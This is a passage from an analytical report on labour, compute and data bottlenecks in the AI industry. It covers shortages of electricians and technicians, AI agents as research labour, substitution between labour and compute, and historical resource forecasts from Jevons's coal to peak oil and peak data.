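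### Apprentices

Moving electricians between sites does not train new ones. ABC estimates, as reported in *Contractor*, that US construction had about 324,000 registered apprentices in the 2025 financial year and that 40,000 completed their training. Independent Electrical Contractors' *Merit Shop Apprenticeship Growth Accelerates, but Construction Workforce Gap Persists* puts completions at 38,000 to 43,000. Both sets of figures cover all construction trades and use estimates to fill gaps in federal data.

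If the same number of apprentices started each year and all of them finished in four and a half years, a pool of 324,000 would produce 72,000 qualified workers a year. The actual number is little more than half of that. Either many apprentices drop out or recruitment has recently grown. If recruitment has grown, completions should rise over the next few years. The Department of Labor (2026) counted more than 386,000 new apprentices between January 2025 and April 2026, but that total covers every occupation, so it is weak evidence about electricians.

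Comparing the 40,000 completions with the 65,000 electricians who leave the occupation each year probably overstates the shortfall. Official statistics count apprentices as electricians from the start, and some of those who leave are probably apprentices who drop out. Many people also work in the trades without finishing a registered programme.

### Abilene, Texas

Local shortages can be severe even when the national supply is growing. Abilene is the site of Stargate, a data centre campus built for OpenAI. The Texas Tribune (2026) interviewed Scotty Wristen, who owns a small electrical firm there. He had lost five workers to data centres, including some who had been with him for five or eight years. He paid $20 an hour, while the data centres offered $35 plus overtime and a daily allowance.

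Gene Lantrip, who builds homes in the town, said houses were taking two months longer to finish. His electrical subcontractor had lost two lead workers and several helpers. The data centre builders found the electricians they needed, and much of the shortage fell on people waiting for houses.

The electricians have moved but are still in the trade, and the building work in Abilene will end. Some may then return to local firms, while others may follow the data centre companies to the next town because they are used to higher pay and have experience those companies want.

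Wristen responded by hiring teenagers straight from high school as apprentices. He described the first four or five months as "hell" because their mistakes wasted time and money. If the apprentices stay in the trade, the data centre will have indirectly added to the supply of electricians, but they will not qualify until about 2030. Wristen also pays for much of the training of people whom a richer employer may later hire. If enough small firms decide that training apprentices is not worth the money, the boom could reduce training instead.

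Bringing in workers from elsewhere is quicker. Texas has made it easier for electricians licensed in Iowa, Alabama and Arkansas to work there, but this leaves fewer electricians in those states. In the ten largest US data centre markets, employment in the relevant trades rose by an average of 22.1 per cent between 2020 and 2025, according to CoStar's *Data center development fuels soaring demand for skilled construction workers* (2026). Some of that growth probably came from workers moving in from other areas.

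### Technicians and cluster engineers

According to Census Bureau figures cited by Introl, US data centre employment rose from 306,000 in 2016 to just over 501,000 in 2023. These figures appear to count everyone in the industry, so the number of technicians is smaller.

Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of a job advertising site, found that US job advertisements mentioning data centres more than doubled in two years, while total advertisements fell by about 12 per cent. About a quarter were for installation and maintenance workers. Those jobs paid $10 an hour (42 per cent) more than similar work elsewhere, which suggests roughly $34 instead of $24. The count includes any advertisement containing the words "data center", and the jobs may differ in location and difficulty, so not all of the premium is evidence of scarcity.

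Employers say recruitment is getting harder. In Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2026*, 53 per cent of operators had difficulty finding qualified candidates, up from 46 per cent in 2025. The share reporting gaps in electrical skills rose from 25 per cent in 2023 to 38 per cent. More operators had lost staff to competitors (28 per cent) than to other industries (10 per cent), so most of those moves left the industry's total workforce unchanged.

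There is much less evidence on cluster engineers. Official statistics have no separate category for them, and general surveys of data centre operators mostly cover power, cooling and ordinary servers. Developers would pay a great deal for good cluster engineers because idle chips are expensive. At $3 an hour per chip, a cluster of 100,000 H100s costs $300,000 an hour, so an engineer who costs $600,000 a year covers that by preventing two hours of downtime a year.

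High pay can attract experienced engineers from cloud companies and supercomputing centres. But newcomers cannot quickly get practice with faults that appear only when tens of thousands of chips run together, because few organisations have clusters that large. As more of these clusters are built, more people can learn to run them, but demand for engineers also rises before the newcomers have much experience.

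### Chip plants and TSMC in Arizona

Chip plants need builders who can install delicate equipment in a cleanroom, then technicians and engineers to keep production running. ABC says worker shortages are more severe near very large industrial projects, including chip plants.

TSMC had this problem at its first plant in Phoenix, Arizona. In July 2023 its chairman at the time, Mark Liu, told investors that production would begin in 2025 instead of 2024 because too few workers had the expertise to install equipment in a semiconductor plant. TSMC planned to send experienced technicians from Taiwan. Local construction unions objected, accusing the company of using the delay as an excuse to bring in cheaper foreign workers.

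TSMC and the unions reached an agreement in December 2023, and the plant began volume production in late 2024. Each side had an interest in its own account of the delay, so it is hard to say how much of it a lack of workers caused. If TSMC was right, a shortage of a few specialists delayed the plant even though the country had more than 8 million construction workers, and national job counts would not have revealed that shortage.

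TSMC has since formed partnerships with community colleges, according to CSIS. These partnerships can supply technicians, but people who have started up an advanced chip plant are still concentrated in places that already have such plants, above all Taiwan. The supply of experienced American workers should grow as the Arizona site expands, because each new plant can borrow staff from the previous one.

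### Novices, modules, migrants and automation

Uptime Institute (2025) found that companies renting out data centre space had, like Wristen, recruited more students and expanded their mentoring, but that high turnover kept overall staffing levels from improving. In the contractors' survey, 83 per cent of firms had lost at least some new field workers within 90 days. Recruiting more beginners therefore adds less to the supply of workers than the number hired suggests.

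Training also requires teachers, as it does at universities, and data centres can draw them away with higher pay. CSIS reports that electricians with data centre experience may earn $80,000 to $120,000 a year in the field, while instructors often earn $50,000 to $70,000. OpenAI has promised $1.5 million for training and recruitment in a partnership with NABTU, a federation of construction unions. CSIS estimates that one specialised training facility costs $5 million to $10 million.

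Builders can move some of the work to a factory. Workers there assemble and test a complete power room or cooling unit, and electricians at the data centre only connect it. A person who wires the same unit every day needs less training than one who must be able to wire any building, and the factory can be in a town with workers to spare. CSIS estimates that an AI data centre needs about 1,800 electrician-hours per megawatt. Moving a third of them to a factory would reduce on-site work at a 100-megawatt data centre by 60,000 hours, or the work of 30 electricians for a year.

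Immigration could add trained workers faster than apprenticeships, and CSIS recommends it as a short-term measure. Recent US immigration enforcement has instead reduced the number of workers available to some firms. In the contractors' survey, 16 per cent of firms said that subcontractors had lost workers because of immigration enforcement in the previous six months, and 12 per cent said that workers had left or failed to appear because of actual or rumoured raids. Seventy-one per cent reported no effect.

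Automation has so far helped more with planning and monitoring than with manual work. Contractors expect AI to affect their firms most in estimating costs and reviewing documents, which are office tasks. Among data centre operators, 71 per cent would trust a suitably trained AI system to analyse sensor data or rank alarms, but only 16 per cent would let one reconfigure electrical and mechanical equipment. Cluster engineers may benefit sooner, since automated systems handled nearly all the interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 training run.

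## Experiments and usage data: AI doing researchers' work

AI developers can now get research labour by running models on chips as well as by hiring people. OpenAI aimed to have an "automated research intern" by September 2026, meaning a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, by the company's own measurements, it has reached that goal.

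A developer with enough chips can start a thousand copies of a trained model at once, whereas training a researcher through a doctorate takes five years or more. But the copies need chips for as long as they work, and those chips could otherwise run experiments or serve customers. Whether AI relieves a shortage of researchers therefore depends on how good its work is and how many chips it needs to do it.

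### Choosing experiments

Researchers write code, run experiments, and decide which experiments are worth running and what the results mean. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well AI models make those decisions. They wrote eight open-ended tasks on subjects such as selecting training data and making models resist adversarial prompts. A sample task, which they left out of the test, is to pick 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages, so that a small model trained on them predicts unseen text as well as possible.

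The person or model taking the test describes each experiment in words. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, then runs it on one H100 and reports the results, so programming skill has little effect on the score. An attempt ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours in total, whichever comes first. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia. At least two experts attempted each task without AI help in designing experiments, and the best attempt became the human standard.

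The main measure is the chip time needed to reach a given score, so a model that takes 20 hours where the expert took 40 is twice as efficient. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts on average. The 95 per cent interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results differed so much between tasks. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

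The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Their final scores, measured relative to the expert's, have improved more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months since 2023 with no significant acceleration. Efficiency can grow faster than final scores because progress tends to slow during an attempt. If an expert's last 20 hours bring only a small improvement, a slightly better model can reach the same score in half the time. So the three-month doubling doesn't mean the quality of AI research doubles every quarter.

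TasteVal leaves out some of the hardest parts of research. It supplies the problem, so it doesn't test whether a model can find one worth solving. Each attempt uses a single chip and runs one experiment at a time, while frontier developers run many large experiments at once.

Every task also comes with a quick, reliable score, but real research often lacks a clear one, so the 2.3-fold result may overstate how useful the models are at work. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. The drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks, and the experts had not attempted this harder version.

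The test also provides little evidence about originality. Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI model to classify 540 of the models' submissions, and none contained a component that was new to the research literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, and most submissions combined known methods.

### Spending on coding agents

Usage data cover real research instead of test problems. In mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the API prices outside customers pay. For the heaviest-using tenth, the figure was above $7,000. The median in April was about $50, according to Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger who read the figure from OpenAI's chart. In October, Epoch AI found that the researchers' spending on coding agents had recently been doubling roughly every month. Six more doublings would raise the median from $600 to $38,400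 a day, so growth at that rate probably can't last long.

At the August rent of nearly $3 an hour, $600 would rent about eight H100s for a day, and $7,000 would rent nearly 100. The agents probably use fewer chips, because API prices normally include a profit margin.

OpenAI also measures how long its agents run. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. Before June, they ran for less total time than the humans worked. If an hour of an agent's time were worth as much as an hour of a researcher's, OpenAI would have roughly quadrupled its research labour without hiring anyone.

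But neither spending nor running time measures output. A researcher's AI bill can rise just because they switch to a more expensive model. Willison suspects that spending jumped in late July because staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Failed attempts by agents also add to costs. Even among successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, over half required at least one human intervention.

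Estimates of output show much smaller gains. Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It used AI models to estimate how long each contribution would have taken an experienced engineer working without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, the estimates for a contributor's work in a single day totalled more than 24 hours on 8 per cent of days, up from 2 per cent a year earlier. These estimates are an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

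Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collect other estimates of productivity gains from AI. Technical workers in one survey reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's staff reported about a fourfold gain, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. These gains are all well below the twelvefold rise in the median OpenAI researcher's spending between April and late August.

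### Labour and compute as two inputs

Even if agents greatly increase the supply of research labour, research may not speed up by the same amount, because ideas also need testing on chips. Economists describe how the two inputs combine with a production function. A common version for research output R, with labour L and experimental compute K, is

R = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

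The halves mean that labour and compute start out equally important. The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how developers respond to prices. If pay rises by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, a developer that minimises its costs will use about σ per cent more compute per researcher. Labour and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. (When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes R = √(K × L).)

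Suppose K and L both start at 1, so output is also 1. The table shows output when labour grows and compute stays fixed.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (easy substitution) | 4.3 | 30 | None |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | None |
| 0.5 (poor substitution) | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |

If labour is a poor substitute for experiments, adding researchers speeds up only part of a project. For example, a ten-day project might need five days to plan an experiment and five to run it. Ten times as much labour would cut the planning to half a day, so the project would take 5.5 days, 1.8 times as fast as before. Even with unlimited labour, the experiment would still take five days. Easy substitution is more plausible if extra researchers can rule out bad ideas without testing them, or learn what they need from much smaller experiments.

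Better researchers can also get more out of the same chips. If the tenfold increase in labour came with the 2.3-fold efficiency of Opus 5.5, the fixed compute would do the work of 2.3 times as much compute. Output would then be 3.7 instead of 1.8 if labour substitutes poorly for compute. Once labour is plentiful, improving the agents' judgement would therefore help far more than adding agents.

### Two estimates from the same companies

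Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how much more compute per employee the companies used as compute became cheaper relative to pay. Their estimate was 2.58, which means compute and employees are easy to substitute for each other.

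They then tried a second version of the model that replaces raw compute with the number of experiments near the size of a frontier training run that a company can run, because larger AI models may need larger experiments. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. The model doesn't allow an elasticity below zero, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

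A hypothetical company shows how the same purchases can support both results. It keeps 100 researchers on constant pay while the price of compute falls to a tenth. Frontier models grow to need 100 times as much compute, and the company buys 100 times as much for research. Measured in raw compute, use rose a hundredfold as the price fell tenfold, so the elasticity is 2. But one frontier-sized experiment now costs ten times as much, and the company runs as many as before, so the elasticity measured in experiments is 0.

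Whitfill and Wu's data cannot show which version is right. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. They acknowledge that this fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance. A wrong ratio matters little if the true ratio was constant, but if the true ratio changed, the second estimate could be badly wrong. The assumed ratio also looks doubtful, because Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 per cent to final training runs.

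The estimate of 2.58 is also less secure evidence for easy substitution than it appears. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, the estimate fell to 0.89, which would make the inputs slight complements. Their headcounts also include staff who do no research.

No later estimate seems to have settled the question. The September 2026 review by Cunningham and colleagues, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls the pair's findings inconclusive and lists no newer attempt. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a theoretical paper from October 2026, assumes that research tasks are complements and leaves the division of compute among its uses to future work.

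Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers could test whether labour and compute are complements by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of each, although this would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If they expect little from doubling either one alone but a great deal from doubling both, labour and compute are probably complements.

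### Agents and experiments on the same chips

The example has so far kept the compute for experiments fixed, but agents use some of it. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that the share of research compute used to run internal coding agents grew 100-fold in the six months to July. The share must have started at 1 per cent or less, since it cannot exceed 100 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for how much any developer spends on running AI for its own research.

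Suppose a developer has 100 chips and 100 researchers, and each chip that runs agents does the work of 10 researchers. The developer can choose how many chips to move from experiments to agents. The table uses the same production function as before, and output starts at 100.

| Chips running agents | Chips for experiments | Labour | Output, easy substitution (σ = 2) | Output, poor substitution (σ = 0.5) |
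|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 90 | 200 | 140 | 124 |
| 20 | 80 | 300 | 172 | 126 |
| 50 | 50 | 600 | 249 | 92 |

If substitution is poor, the developer does best by running agents on about 16 chips, which raises output by 27 per cent. If half the chips run agents, the developer has six times as much labour as at the start but produces less research. A rapid rise in the use of agents could therefore slow research if it went too far.

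Agents can also save chip time by planning experiments more carefully. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments. It needed about 28 per cent less chip time to reach the same score, although the result was also consistent with no saving, and its total costs rose by 53 per cent. On a single H100 at $2.50 an hour, the extra thinking cost roughly $140 and saved less than $30 of chip time. If the same experiments ran on 1,000 H100s, the thinking would cost no more but save over $27,000. Extra thinking is therefore most likely to pay for itself in the large experiments that frontier developers run.

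OpenAI's records suggest that it has plenty of other uses for research chips. In August, for security reasons, it restricted where its researchers could run the Astra model. Computing capacity allocated to one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent in the following week, but training on other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed capacity.

Chips that run internal agents can't serve customers, and Anthropic had to limit even paying customers when it was short of compute. Using agents therefore eases a developer's shortage of researchers but worsens its shortage of chips. The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, far too slowly to support monthly doubling across the industry for long.

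### Whether better AI can keep speeding up research

Agents might need fewer chips as they improve, because better AI can help find more efficient algorithms, which lead to better AI. Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong this feedback would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or compute. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score.

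In their rough calculation, 1 per cent more research effort eventually makes algorithms 1 per cent more efficient, which raises the index by 0.065 points. A one-point improvement must therefore add about 15 per cent to research effort to lead to at least one more point. If Anthropic's staff really became four times as productive while its models gained 16 points, each point added about 9 per cent. On these figures, each point of improvement leads to only about 0.6 of another.

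Jaffe and Sherburn point out that this leaves out the benefit of choosing experiments better. Including it could take the feedback past the threshold if AI ran all the research and its efficiency kept rising at the recent rate. If a third of research spending still went on people, the feedback would fall short whenever experiments took more than about 30 per cent of spending. Developers that use so much of their compute for experiments would find it hard to stay below that share. Cunningham and Whitfill nevertheless write, in a note published by the research group METR (2026), that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

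### Testing and checking

When AI speeds up some research tasks, the remaining ones take up more of researchers' time. OpenAI reports that its agents are good at finding faults in research software, and that attendance has fallen at office hours that several teams held to help researchers with experiments. But high-level planning still makes up a very small share of what the agents write, and people still judge which results to pursue. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the important bottlenecks, and says that compute may matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

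In August 2026, OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, although its compute had also grown significantly. More experiments use more chips and produce more results to check.

Checking results takes judgement, which the models in TasteVal sometimes lacked. The strongest human experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. An agent that mistakes random variation for progress creates more work for the experienced researchers who check its results, and they are already the hardest to replace.

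## Historical cases: coal, oil, nitrates, metals, cod and pilots

Since the 1860s, economists and scientists have forecast shortages of coal, wheat, metals and oil, but most of the shortages came late or not at all. Some supplies that should have lasted indefinitely did collapse, including a major fishery and a navy's corps of trained pilots.

### British coal

In the 1860s Britain used more coal than all other countries put together. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons asked how long that could last. He calculated that British consumption was growing by about 3.5 per cent a year. At that rate, annual consumption would rise from 83.6 million tons in 1861 to 2,607.5 million in 1961, and the country would burn about 100 billion tons in 110 years. The geologist Edward Hull had estimated that Britain had only 83 billion tons within 4,000 feet of the surface.

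Jevons called Britain's coal mines "literally inexhaustible", but he expected that miners would have to dig deeper, coal would become expensive, and growth would have to slow within a century. He also saw that the size of the reserve mattered less than people supposed. If Britain had 50 per cent more coal, he guessed, its growth would peak perhaps a generation later. With steady growth of 3.5 per cent, the extra coal would last less than 12 years.

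Jevons argued that more efficient engines had always increased coal use, though many people hoped they would save coal. In under a century, the work a steam engine got from a given amount of coal had risen at least tenfold, which was why mines, mills and waterworks had installed so many engines. Missemer (2012) describes this as a rebound effect, in which a more efficient technology makes energy cheaper to use and so increases total consumption.

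Whether coal use rises or falls depends on how strongly buyers respond to a lower price. If a furnace needs half as much coal per ton of iron, and cheaper iron leads customers to buy three times as much, coal use rises by 50 per cent. If they buy only one and a half times as much, coal use falls by 25 per cent.

British coal output peaked in 1913 at 292 million tonnes, according to Our World in Data's *The death of UK coal in five charts* (2019). That was less than 60 per cent of what Jevons's growth rate implied. Coal supplied more than 95 per cent of Britain's energy in 1900, almost half in 1970 and less than 3 per cent in 2023, as natural gas, nuclear power and renewables replaced it. Since 2001 the country has imported more coal than it has mined, a trade that Jevons had dismissed as a "commercial impossibility and absurdity". By 2025 output was down to 120,000 tonnes, though a great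 deal of coal was still underground. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *DUKES 2026 Chapter 2* (2026) attributes the contraction since 2000 to falling demand.

Jevons's point about efficiency has also been applied to AI. In January 2025, after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a capable model that was unusually cheap to run, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote "Jevons paradox strikes again". Buyers have so far kept increasing their spending on AI chips even as performance per dollar has improved, which is consistent with the paradox. They might have spent more anyway, so this does not prove that efficiency caused the increase, but it gives little reason to expect better chips to end the shortage.

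The rest of Jevons's argument applies poorly to chips, because buying them helps pay for the factories that make more, whereas mining coal made the remaining coal harder to reach.

### What a finite resource should cost

Jevons expected coal prices to rise because mines would get deeper. In 1931 the American economist Harold Hotelling showed that the price of a finite resource should rise even if extraction never gets harder. His rule is that, in a competitive market, the price minus the marginal cost of extraction (the cost of extracting one more unit) must rise at the rate of interest (Livernois, 2009, *On the Empirical Significance of the Hotelling Rule*).

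Consider the owner of a barrel of oil that sells for $80 and costs $50 to extract. Selling it now brings in $30, which grows to $31.50 after a year in a bank at 5 per cent. If owners expect to clear more than $31.50 by waiting, they hold their oil back, which raises today's price. If they expect less, they sell now, which lowers it. The market settles only when both choices pay the same. With a constant extraction cost c and an interest rate i, the price p in year t is

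p(t) = c + (p(0) − c) × (1 + i)^t

After ten years the owner should earn about $49 a barrel after extraction costs, and the barrel should sell for about $99. If better equipment has meanwhile cut extraction costs from $50 to $20, the price should be only $69. The oil has become cheaper for buyers even though its value in the ground has grown as Hotelling predicted. Real prices have often differed widely from what the rule predicts, partly because owners cannot foresee new deposits, new methods or changes in demand.

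The rule depends on the owner being able to wait. An oil company can leave a barrel in the ground, but the owner of an AI chip who switches it off for a night loses that night's computing, and a newer model may soon make the chip less valuable. So there is no reason to expect chip rents to climb steadily with the interest rate. Publishers are closer to oil owners, since they can hold back an archive from AI developers in the hope of a better offer. But publishers, unlike oil owners, can sell the same product to several buyers.

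### American oil

M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, tried to predict quantities instead of prices. *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* (Hubbert, 1956) starts from the facts that production of a finite resource begins at zero and eventually returns to zero, and that the area under the production curve equals the total amount ever extracted.

Hubbert estimated that the United States would produce 150 billion barrels of crude oil in all, of which it had already produced about 52.5 billion. Output was still rising, and old oilfields decline slowly, so his production curve had to leave enough oil for a long tail. These constraints left little choice about the curve's shape, and it peaked around 1965. As with Jevons's coal, increasing the total by a third, to 200 billion barrels, delayed the peak only slightly, to about 1970.

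Hubbert drew these curves by hand. He later based them on the logistic equation, according to Deming (2023), in *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory*. In that version,

yearly output = a × Q × (1 − Q/U)

where Q is the oil produced so far, U is the total that people will ever produce, and a is the early growth rate. Output grows almost exponentially while Q is small, peaks when half the oil is gone, and then falls as it rose.

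American output did peak in 1970, at 3.5 billion barrels, and Hubbert became famous. By 2008 output had fallen to 1.8 billion. Then companies learned to drill sideways through shale and crack the rock with high-pressure water, which released oil that earlier methods could not reach. Output passed the 1970 peak in 2018. The US Energy Information Administration's *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026) reports a record of 13.7 million barrels a day in 2025, or about 5 billion a year, and forecasts slightly more for 2026. By 2021 the country had produced 239 billion barrels, well over Hubbert's higher estimate of all it would ever produce.

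Deming argues that the method was unsound from the start because Hubbert admitted that a production curve could have "one or several maxima". Hubbert's own example was Illinois, where production first peaked soon after 1905, declined for about 25 years, and then reached a much higher peak in 1940 because explorers had begun using seismographs to find oil. Deming is a hostile critic who also blames Hubbert's politics, but he is right that nobody could have known from the first peak whether a second would follow. Hubbert's forecast was still a good one for the oil that 1950s methods could recover, and after 1970 output took 38 years to start rising again.

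How much people will ever produce also depends on the price. EIA reports that oil companies in the two largest parts of the Permian, the region where output is growing most, needed $63 to $69 a barrel to cover their costs in 2026. The average price through August was $84. If prices fell to $50, drillers would leave much of that oil in the ground. JPT's *US Crude Output Hits New High in 2025* (2026) reports that EIA expects higher prices and more productive shale wells to raise output again in 2027.

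Output can fall because demand falls, even when supply is plentiful. Deming cites the geologist Peter McCabe on Pennsylvania's anthracite, a hard coal whose output followed a nearly symmetrical Hubbert curve. Plenty of anthracite remains, and output fell because customers wanted less of it. The drop in new computing doctoral students in 2025 should be interpreted with the same care, because applications were rising, which cannot be seen from student numbers alone.

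### Wheat, nitrates and synthetic ammonia

In 1898 the British chemist William Crookes, in *Address of the President before the British Association*, warned that "England and all civilized nations" were in danger of running short of bread. The world had 516.5 million bread-eaters, who needed 2,324 million bushels of wheat a year for food and seed. The latest harvest had supplied 1,921 million, and stores had covered only 300 million of the gap. Farmers had been adding about 4 million acres of food crops a year since 1869, and Crookes thought they could hardly double that pace. He believed the United States had practically no unploughed prairie left that was suitable for wheat. His later book, *The Wheat Problem*, predicted a serious shortage by 1931.

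The Spectator compared the speech with Jevons's "sensational predictions" of a world coal famine, though Jevons had never predicted one. Crookes also proposed that chemists make fertiliser from the nitrogen in the air. If land was limited, farmers had to grow more on each acre, and for that they needed nitrogen fertiliser. Much of the world's supply came from nitrate beds in Chile, which were limited too.

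In October 1908, the German chemist Fritz Haber patented a way to make ammonia. He combined nitrogen with hydrogen at high temperature and pressure, in the presence of iron (Erisman et al., 2008, *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world*). Carl Bosch then turned the method into an industrial process. When the Royal Navy cut off Germany's Chilean nitrate in the First World War, the first plant switched from fertiliser to explosives. By the spring of 1917, two giant plants were producing enough to keep Germany fighting, according to American Scientist.

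The wheat shortage did not come when Crookes had predicted. In 1930 the chemist Henry Armstrong, looking back on the speech in *Future Food Supply*, called Crookes a "romancer", and in 1931 wheat farmers were suffering from a glut and very low prices. Synthetic ammonia was only a small part of the reason. Farmers in countries such as Canada, Australia and Argentina had found far more land for wheat than Crookes thought possible, and heavy use of synthetic fertiliser on food crops came mostly after the Second World War.

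Erisman et al. estimate that synthetic nitrogen was feeding 48 per cent of the world's population by 2008. The estimate assumes that without the extra nitrogen, other improvements would have raised farm productivity by only 20 per cent between 1950 and 2000. Crookes was wrong about land but right that the world would need synthetic nitrogen, although the need came several decades later than he predicted.

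Crookes's problem is a useful test of the idea that AI agents will relieve a shortage of researchers, because in both cases easing one shortage increases demand for another input. Factories replaced scarce nitrate deposits with an energy-intensive process, which used at least 32 megajoules per kilogram of nitrogen, while agents replace years of doctoral training with work that uses many chips.

But agents are a much less complete substitute for researchers than factory nitrogen was for Chilean nitrates. Wheat can use nitrogen from either source equally well, while an agent that runs experiments well but seldom checks its results replaces only part of a researcher. The delay also looks far shorter for AI. The first ammonia plant opened about 15 years after Crookes's speech, while agents went from a minor expense to a large one at OpenAI within months.

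### The bet on five metals

The biologist Paul Ehrlich expected population growth to make raw materials scarcer and more expensive. The economist Julian Simon expected the opposite, because high prices encourage people to find more of a material, use less of it and invent alternatives. In 1980 they bet on metal prices. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and notionally bought $200 worth of each. Simon would pay the difference if the $1,000 basket cost more in September 1990, after adjusting for inflation, and Ehrlich would pay it if the basket cost less.

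The world's population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, yet all five metals became cheaper in real terms. The basket had lost 58 per cent of its value, so Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

Simon had been lucky with his dates. Metal prices were high in 1980 after the commodity boom of the 1970s. An international agreement also held up the price of tin by buying surplus metal until 1985, when the money ran out and the price crashed. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski later reran the bet for ten-year periods going back to 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won more often than Simon. Those wins would not have proved that metals were running out, because a mining strike, a war or a building boom in China can raise the price of copper without changing how much is in the ground.

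The outcome of a bet on AI chips would likewise have depended on when it was made. A bet on growing abundance made when H100 rents were at their peak would have won easily by December 2025, but the same bet made that December would have been losing by August 2026. Neither result is much evidence about the next ten years. A price shows how scarce something is on a given day, but forecasting scarcity also requires knowing what producers are building.

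### Peak data

AI has already had its own version of peak oil, over training data. Large language models learn mostly from text that people have written, and each generation has used more of it. In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a conference that data was "the fossil fuel of AI" and that the field had reached "peak data". Stanford HAI cites Epoch AI projections that developers could exhaust the stock of human-written text between 2026 and 2032.

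Text can be used again after training, unlike petrol burned in an engine. A second developer can use the same web page, and so can the first developer's next model. Developers can still run out of text that a model has not seen before, but repeating text helps to some extent. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text up to about four times was almost as useful as training on new text.

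The projected date of exhaustion depends little on the size of the stock, for the reason Jevons gave. If the largest training set grows 2.5-fold a year, doubling the stock of usable text delays exhaustion by only nine months. The date depends far more on whether developers keep enlarging their training sets at that pace.

The best known of several substitutes is synthetic data, meaning text that AI models generate. Its value depends on the stage of training. In pre-training, when a model learns general patterns from an enormous body of text, Stanford HAI finds no definitive evidence that synthetic data can fully make up for a lack of real data. Replacing all the real text can make models deteriorate, but keeping some of it avoids this. In some cases, mixing real and synthetic text speeds up training by a factor of five to ten, but the finished model is no better than one trained on real text.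 Training only on synthetic text has worked mainly for small models and narrow tasks.

The evidence is much stronger for post-training, when developers refine a model for particular skills. Synthetic examples have helped models reason and handle long documents.

Developers can also choose their training text more carefully. Olmo 3, an open model, was trained on substantially less text than its leading rivals after its developers removed duplicates and selected for quality. Stanford HAI calls the results comparable on several tests, which is generous. On a well-known mathematics competition, Olmo 3 scored 78 per cent and xAI's Grok 4 scored 93 per cent, so Olmo 3 made about three times as many errors. That is still a strong result, since Grok 4 has nearly 90 times as many parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

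Some companies are buying text that was never freely available, as Amazon did in May 2025 when it licensed articles from The New York Times. Like shale oil, this text was already well known and became worth the cost once the easy supply ran low.

Outsiders cannot tell whether leading developers have reached the limit, because the developers keep the size of their training sets secret. If they have, their models have kept improving anyway. Developers probably were running short of fresh public text, but the conclusion that AI would therefore stall was wrong, or at least premature.

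Unlike oil, text is replenished as people write, but AI may be interfering with that. AI has generated more than half of newly published online content since January 2025, according to research by the firm Graphite cited by Stanford HAI. Developers who want human writing have to separate it from the rest. People may also write less in public when they can ask a chatbot instead. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) found that activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, fell by about a quarter within six months of ChatGPT's release, relative to similar sites that ChatGPT affected less. The old answers remain, but future models will have fewer new ones to learn from.

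### How fishing reduces later catches

Fisheries scientists have studied this kind of problem for much longer, because the fish that boats catch today are also the parents of the fish they hope to catch later. In 1954 the biologist Milner Schaefer published a simple model of it. In yearly steps, it is the stock equation with breeding as the source of additions:

S(t+1) = S(t) + a × S(t) × (1 − S(t)/M) − C(t)

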